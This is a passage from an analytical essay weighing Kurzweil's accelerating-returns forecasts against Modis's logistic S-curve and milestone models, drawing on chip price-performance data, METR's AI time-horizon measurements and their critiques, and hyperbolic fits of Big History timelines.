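For AI, the most direct comparison with Kurzweil uses his preferred measure, computing per constant dollar. He had found its doubling time shrinking to one year, but it has since grown longer. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI compared 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that calculations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. This figure leaves out gains from low-precision arithmetic, which AI programs tolerate well, but it is still far longer than the five or six months that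 Kurzweil's date of 2045 requires.

This is better evidence for Modis than any of his own fits. Kurzweil could reply that graphics chips still belong to the integrated-circuit paradigm, and that he always expected its progress to slow. But his forecast depends on the next paradigm restoring the old pace, and stacked chips have not yet done so.

Progress in AI comes from better algorithms and larger budgets as well as falling prices. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs each AI system on the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes.

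METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements for METR, using much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The doubling time has therefore shortened on METR's figures, whereas on a single logistic curve it can only lengthen.

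### Can the data tell the two curves apart?

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that a levelling-off fits METR's data just as well as exponential growth does. They fitted a single S-curve to the fifteen leading models released up to November 2025, and its midpoint fell on 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

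Most of that advantage comes from how Ge and colleagues measured error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so every doubling counts equally. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so the few most recent models, with horizons of hours, outweigh all the earlier ones. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

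AI systems have already exceeded the ceiling that the curve implies. The fitted midpoint is mid-2025, when the best systems had time horizons of around two hours. A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value, so the ceiling would be around four hours. Within eighteen months, METR was reporting horizons roughly ten times as long.

Their other model is more interesting because it resembles Kurzweil's succession of paradigms. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for the training that teaches it to reason step by step. They prove that a product of several staggered S-curves can grow roughly exponentially until the last component passes its midpoint, and then flattens. So growth that has been exponential could still plateau soon, unless someone finds another component as important as reasoning. Their fit put the midpoint for reasoning at 6 June 2026,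 and the model's forecast diverges from METR's exponential in early July.

METR's November results are therefore a first test, and they favour the exponential. The test is limited because it covers only a few months and the set of tasks changed. A new component may also have arrived in the meantime, in which case the forecast would be wrong but the model would not be refuted.

How much room METR's measurements leave for a nearby ceiling depends partly on the accuracy of the human task times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend with allowance for errors in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains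 untested.

If such errors hid a 20 percent lengthening of the doubling time, which is a generous assumption, the logistic formula would put AI at one sixth of its ceiling, and the ceiling at tasks of about six working weeks. The same data would also fit a much higher ceiling, or none at all. The measurements have ruled out a ceiling at a few hours but provide little evidence for or against one at a few months.

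Whether growth follows an S-curve also depends on the unit of measurement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated how hard each task is for an AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they also estimated each system's underlying ability, which has no natural unit. On their scale, ability rises along nearly the same line as the logarithm of METR's horizons, so progress that is exponential in hours is roughly linear in ability. Modis's claim that all growth is logistic is therefore incomplete until he specifies what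 to measure.

The choice of tasks also matters. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one of METR's new tests, AI systems designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts on METR's scale with data on real work inside AI companies. At a success rate of 80 percent, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Horizons in OpenAI's real work also grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. These findings are a serious objection to treating METR's chart as a measure of AI in general, but they are not yet evidence of an S-curve, because a slower exponential would look the same over four months.

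### A sum of S-curves

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) make the closest thing to a modern version of Modis's argument in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, which cites him. They describe AI as a series of waves, each a logistic curve, and add the waves together. Their main data are the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. Three waves fit this count with an R² of 0.9996 (1 would be exact), compared with 0.945 for an exponential. The third wave, deep learning, has its midpoint in mid-2024. They expect it to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough, and conclude that the singularity is not coming soon.

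They repeated the exercise with AI papers posted online from 2008 to 2023 and got a midpoint in late 2024. Logistic fits to Internet users and to transistors in graphics chips approach saturation after 2035, which they take to mean that data and computing power will run short. Modis had expected the chips to reach their ceiling by the late 2020s and the Internet boom to be over already.

The close fit is less impressive than it looks because three waves require ten adjustable numbers, while an exponential needs two or three. The data also stop before the third wave's midpoint, at about 42 percent of its fitted ceiling, which is too early for a reliable estimate by the standard of Modis's 1994 study.

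Jin and colleagues' own results show that their ceiling is uncertain. They also fitted separate curves to systems from universities, from industry and from collaborations between the two. The third-wave ceilings for these groups add up to about 1,190 systems, while the fit to the total gives 1,665. The fits put each group's midpoint no later than late 2022, but the total's in mid-2024. A small group of unclassified systems might explain part of the gap between the ceilings, but probably not all 470 systems. The fits disagree even though all four have an R² above 0.998.

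More seriously, Jin and colleagues count systems and papers, which doesn't measure how capable the systems are. Car makers could release fewer new models each year while the cars kept getting better, and AI companies could likewise build fewer well-known systems that are each far more capable. The conclusion also depends mostly on the assumption about breakthroughs. Jin and colleagues expect a new wave to begin before the third is exhausted, as happened twice before, but their model can't predict how large it would be.

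If AI does slow down, a fitted curve will not show why. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's chart helped inspire calls for a slowdown from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders, among others. If those calls succeed, the result might well look like an S-curve, and Modis could count it as another case of society restraining a runaway trend, although the restraint would have come from people who saw an exponential and were not confident it would stop by itself.

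## The timeline of milestones from the Big Bang to AI

Kurzweil and Modis both rely on Modis's milestones to judge whether change as a whole is speeding up, which transistor counts and GDP cannot show. Kurzweil reprinted the milestones as evidence of acceleration, and Modis used them to forecast when the acceleration would end.

### From 302 dates to 28 milestones

In his 2002 study, Modis gathered thirteen lists of major events, containing 302 dates in total, from sources such as Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the American Museum of Natural History and the biochemist Paul Boyer. He sorted the dates into time bins that were longer for earlier periods, chose the bins so that each held one cluster of dates, and took the peak of each cluster as a canonical milestone. This produced 28 milestones, starting with the Big Bang and ending with the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, both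 dated 1995.

Modis acknowledges many of the weaknesses. In the 2012 chapter, he says that he supplied the dates for Boyer's list, which came without any, and that another list consisted of his own guesses. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates. Some of the sources were weak to begin with, such as a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

A more serious problem is that, in the raw data, the dates of the last two milestones, 1950 and 1995, appear in only one of the thirteen lists, Modis's own. He added that list partly because the others neglected the twentieth century.

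The bins also affect the result. If each bin is a few times longer than the next and yields one milestone, the gaps between milestones will shrink by a fairly steady factor regardless of what happened in history. Modis says he based the bins on the clusters, and some of the clusters are surely real, but the curve's smoothness is poor evidence for a law of nature.

### Turning gaps into amounts of change

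Modis defines the importance of a milestone as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that the most important milestones in history are all about equally important. If I is that shared importance and ΔTᵢ the gap between milestone i and the next, the change at milestone i is

ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ

With I set to 1, the 45-year gap between 1950 and 1995 gives the 1950 milestone (nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor) a change of 1/45, or 0.022. A gap half as long would have doubled the change. Change therefore measures only how soon the next milestone came, so nobody can calculate it for the latest milestone.

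Modis plots these values against the milestone's number, not its date, because a graph against time would be flat for billions of years and nearly vertical at the end. This makes an exponential behave in an unusual way. Ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity, but here a constant rise in change from one milestone to the next means that the gaps shrink by a constant ratio r. If the first gap is g, the time taken by infinitely many milestones is finite:

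g + gr + gr² + … = g / (1 − r)

The exponential forecast that Modis tabulated in 2022 implies a first gap of 13.7 years after 1995, with each later gap 0.474 times as long as the one before. The gaps add up to 26 years, which puts infinite change in 2021. In the 2012 chapter, Modis places it within a year of 2022. His other forecast uses the bell-shaped logistic life cycle, so the gaps stop shrinking and then widen.

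| Milestone | Exponential forecast | Logistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The logistic curve fitted the 2002 data somewhat better than the exponential, with a chi-square of 20.2 against 28.3, but Modis called this a weak argument in 2012. He reports in the 2022 paper that the two curves describe the data about equally well except at the last point, where the exponential is too high. The statistical case for a slowdown therefore depended on that one point, the 45-year gap, and both of its dates come from his own list. He had also set the error margins for the most recent milestones arbitrarily, since each had only one entry.

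### AI arrives between the two forecasts

In a 2020 update, Modis pointed out that no new milestone had appeared in 2008, 2015 or 2018, and took this to confirm that there was no need for a singularity. Two years later he counted five missing milestones.

Change did not become infinite in 2021, so the exponential forecast has failed. But its failure does not confirm the logistic forecast, because a forecast of one milestone every 45 years forever would have passed the same test. Modis alone also decided what counted as a milestone. In 2012 he made light of a suggestion that Facebook belonged on the list, but in his 2025 table he included social media in the same milestone as AI.

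Kurzweil had rejected this kind of extrapolation long before. When the writer Kevin Kelly cited an extended version of one of Kurzweil's milestone plots against him, Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called the extension "utterly invalid". Both axes of that plot are logarithmic, and he said its only purpose was to show that change had accelerated. He thought an extension might be valid if the horizontal time axis were linear, so the failed forecast counts against one way of reading the milestones but not against the law of accelerating returns.

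Then, in 2025, Modis declared AI a new milestone and dated it to 2023. That was 14 years after the exponential's date and 10 years before the logistic's, so the logistic forecast was only slightly better. (His 2002 paper had actually printed 2038, because he counted the 38 years from 2000 instead of 1995.)

Modis refitted the curve to human history alone, using 14 milestones drawn from 128 events. Three of the source lists came from the earlier study: Sagan's, Boyer's and one that Modis had compiled with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz. He added 25 milestones from ChatGPT after checking and editing them. A few scientists, including two Nobel laureates, suggested one or two events each.

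The new curve peaks at milestone 13.75, between the Internet at 13 and AI at 14. The 2002 curve peaked just before the Internet, around 1990. One more milestone has occurred since the 2002 curve, and the peak has moved later by almost one milestone. Modis regards the two results as largely compatible, but if the estimated peak keeps moving with the present, there may be no real peak.

Modis now expects the next milestone in 2050–2052 and the one after that in 2085–2092. His forecast therefore includes another gap about as short as the previous one before change begins to slow noticeably.

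### What the recent gaps show

Readers can check the slowdown from the dates in the 2025 paper without fitting a curve. The last column shows what would have happened if each gap since the Renaissance had been 42 percent as long as the one before, which is close to the ratio for the first two steps.

| Period | Gap in years | Share of previous gap | Gap at a constant 42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance to Industrial Revolution | 311 | | 311 |
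| Industrial Revolution to modern physics | 127 | 41% | 131 |
| Modern physics to nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor | 55 | 43% | 55 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor to the Internet | 44 | 80% | 23 |
| Internet to AI | 28 | 64% | 10 |

The last two gaps are much longer than a constant ratio implies, which favours Modis. They are also evidence against Kurzweil's claim that the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade. If the rate had doubled every ten years since 1951, and the next milestone came in 1995, about six more should have followed by 2023. Modis lists only one, although Kurzweil could reply that he would count more events.

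But by Modis's own measure, change rose by 25 percent from the modern physics milestone to the 1951 milestone, and by another 57 percent from there to the Internet. Every gap between milestones in the table since the domestication of fire is shorter than the one before it, so the falling side of his bell curve is entirely a forecast.

The gaps between milestones have also shrunk more slowly before. The gap leading up to the Renaissance was 70 percent as long as the previous one, but each of the next three was only about 40 percent as long as the one before it. Modis described such a pattern in 2002, when he divided history into seven phases in which the rate of change rose and then held steady. He saw the twentieth century as a steady period and expected the rate to fall next, although each earlier steady period had ended in a new rise.

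The apparent slowdown depends on just three dates, 1951, 1995 and 2023. If AI's milestone were 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the last gap would be 17 years, or 39 percent of the previous gap, restoring the old ratio. But Kurzweil lists the personal computer as a separate event 14 years before the Web. Adding it to Modis's list 14 years before the Internet would split the 44-year gap into 30 and 14 years. The 28-year gap before AI would then be twice as long as the gap before it, which would be much better evidence for Modis.

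Modis's rule is to use the date when society began to feel an event's impact. That makes 2023 a reasonable choice for AI, but he does not apply the rule consistently. He groups the discovery of DNA's structure with nuclear energy around 1951, long before genetics affected many people's lives. His alternative dates, based on the most outstanding events in each cluster, give gaps between milestones of 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. By these dates, acceleration stopped for one interval and then resumed.

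### Equal importance and fading memory

The milestone for modern physics combines 19 events, among them the telephone, radio, cars, aeroplanes and the First World War. In his 2002 paper, Modis wrote that a milestone that combines several simultaneous events carries their combined importance. This is hard to reconcile with treating the modern physics milestone as only equal in importance to the Internet. If it were twice as important, its change would be 2/55, or 0.036, about the same as the Internet's 1/28, so a small disagreement about importance can remove a century of acceleration.

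In his 2026 paper, Modis defends the assumption that the milestones are equally important by arguing that each one reshaped later human development. That is a good reason to include an event, but it does not show that all the events matter equally. He now calls the method a heuristic rather than a precise measurement.

The events may also seem to crowd together because people remember recent ones better. Modis raised this possibility himself in an afterthought to the 2012 chapter. He asked whether people a thousand years from now will know what the Internet was, and said that fading memory would be enough to explain the exponential pattern.

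Modis replied to the objection in 2025 that people should still recognize a handful of supremely important events, however long ago they happened. He added that the fit depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything of that rank. The second point is fair, but if only six milestones determine the forecast, the billions of years before them add little evidence that history follows a logistic law.

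The way events are grouped into milestones can also bias the timeline, even if no event is forgotten. Modis treats the printing press, Columbus's voyages and Galileo's experiments as one milestone, though they span about 150 years, but he separates nuclear energy from the Internet, which he dates 44 years apart. A historian in the year 3000 might combine nuclear energy, computers, the Internet and AI into one technological revolution. Correcting for this bias would weaken the evidence for a singularity, but it would also flatten the steep rise that Modis's bell curve depends on.

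Another difficulty is that Modis interprets shortening intervals in opposite ways. His milestone model treats milestones as equally important, so a shorter gap means a larger change. But when he discussed Windows in 2012, he took shorter intervals between versions as a sign that the technology was nearing exhaustion. In that model, steps near the end of the envelope curve are smaller as well as shorter.

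Modis can consistently hold both views if successive products bring smaller improvements while milestones stay equally important. But he needs a way to measure improvement and importance independently of timing. Without one, applying his reading of Windows to the milestones would suggest that history is almost complete, and applying his reading of the milestones to Windows would suggest that Vista brought more change than XP.

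### Entropy and population growth

In recent papers, Modis tries to give the bell curve a basis in physics. He defines entropy as a system's information content, and complexity as its capacity to take in information at a given time. His main illustration, taken from the physicist Sean Carroll, is cream mixing into a cup of coffee. The cup is easy to describe at first, when the cream lies on top, and again at the end, when the mixture is uniform. Complexity is highest in between, when the swirls are most intricate, while entropy increases throughout.

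From this Modis proposes that complexity C is the rate at which entropy S grows:

C = dS/dt

If entropy follows an S-curve, complexity must follow a bell curve. Modis admitted in 2026 that this relationship comes from his chosen definitions and does not hold rigorously in general. For example, a system in equilibrium would have no complexity.

The coffee cup is a closed system, whereas human society takes in energy from the sun. Modis himself describes the world his milestones cover as an open system. The tendency of closed systems to become simple as they approach equilibrium may be relevant to the distant future of the universe, but it gives no reason to expect a peak this century.

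The formula does not fit his milestone calculation either. If complexity is a rate, the entropy gained between two milestones is that rate multiplied by the time between them, or (I/ΔTᵢ) × ΔTᵢ = I. Entropy would then rise by the same amount at every milestone, which would give a straight line on his graph. Modis gets an S-curve instead by adding up the complexity values without multiplying them by time.

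Modis has also changed what the bell curve represents. In 2002 it showed the increase in complexity at each milestone (ΔC), so a decline would have meant that complexity was still growing, but more slowly. In the 2025 paper he uses the same calculation to conclude that complexity itself is about to fall. The earlier reading follows from his definition of ΔC.

The 2025 and 2026 papers also suggest population growth as a possible cause. Modis fits a logistic curve to world population since 1950 and finds that yearly growth peaked in 1997. The bell curve of yearly population growth runs 23 to 25 years ahead of the one for complexity, about as long as a newborn takes to grow up and begin to contribute. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument that a shrinking population innovates less.

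More people plausibly produce more inventions, but Modis says the match does not prove causation. The 25-year lag adds little support, because the peaks of any two single-peaked curves are some distance apart, and the complexity curve has no data after its supposed peak. The argument also assumes that people will keep doing the inventing, which Vinge expects superhuman machines to change.

### The same series as a hyperbola

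Modis's exponential in milestone number becomes a hyperbola when plotted against calendar time. If the gaps between milestones shrink by a constant ratio, the rate of milestones is proportional to 1/(t* − t), which becomes infinite at date t*. This is a true mathematical singularity of the kind Kurzweil says he does not predict.

Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, fitted such a curve to Modis's milestones from the origin of the Milky Way onwards and found a singularity in 2029. Fitting a curve to a list that the physicist Alexander Panov compiled independently gave 2027. Korotayev had doubted how both men chose and dated their events, but the agreement between the lists persuaded him that the acceleration was real.

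Korotayev does not expect infinite change in 2027 or 2029. He compares the result with a hyperbola that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960. That curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed, and population had already begun to diverge from it in the early 1970s. He therefore interprets the singularity as a sign that a long acceleration is about to give way to a slowdown, and thinks the slowdown began some decades ago.

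The population example shows that a trend can accelerate for centuries and then turn before its mathematical singularity. This supports Modis's argument, but the close fit to the milestones is weak evidence. When Korotayev applied the same method to the early universe, he obtained an almost perfect fit and warned that the method itself could produce it. When dates are spread so widely, the gap between two events nearly equals the time between one of them and the singularity, so a rate defined as one divided by the gap will follow a hyperbola almost automatically. He applied this warning only to the cosmic series, but Modis's dates also span many orders of magnitude.

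In *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, LePoire tries to combine acceleration and levelling off in one model. He divides history since the formation of the Earth into three phases, in which genes, brains and then writing carried information. The phases began roughly 5 billion, 5 million and 5,000 years ago. Each contains about six smaller transitions, each about three times faster than the last, so each phase is about a thousand times faster than the one before.

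If y is the share of the ceiling reached so far, LePoire's growth rule is

dy/dt = k [y(1 − y)]²

When y is small, this is close to ky², which produces the same hyperbola as Korotayev's fit. As y approaches 1, growth slows to a stop. The percentage growth rate on this curve keeps rising until y reaches one third, so data from before that point would look like an approach to infinity even though the curve has a ceiling.

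LePoire suggests that if the turning point came around 2000, the twenty-first century might bring change at about the pace of the twentieth, without further acceleration. But his scheme doesn't establish that date. Its transitions follow a regular pattern (5 billion years ago, 1.5 billion, 500 million and so on), which he presents as one possible way to organise history. He says Modis's milestones could be the first half of a logistic curve or a sequence leading to a singularity.
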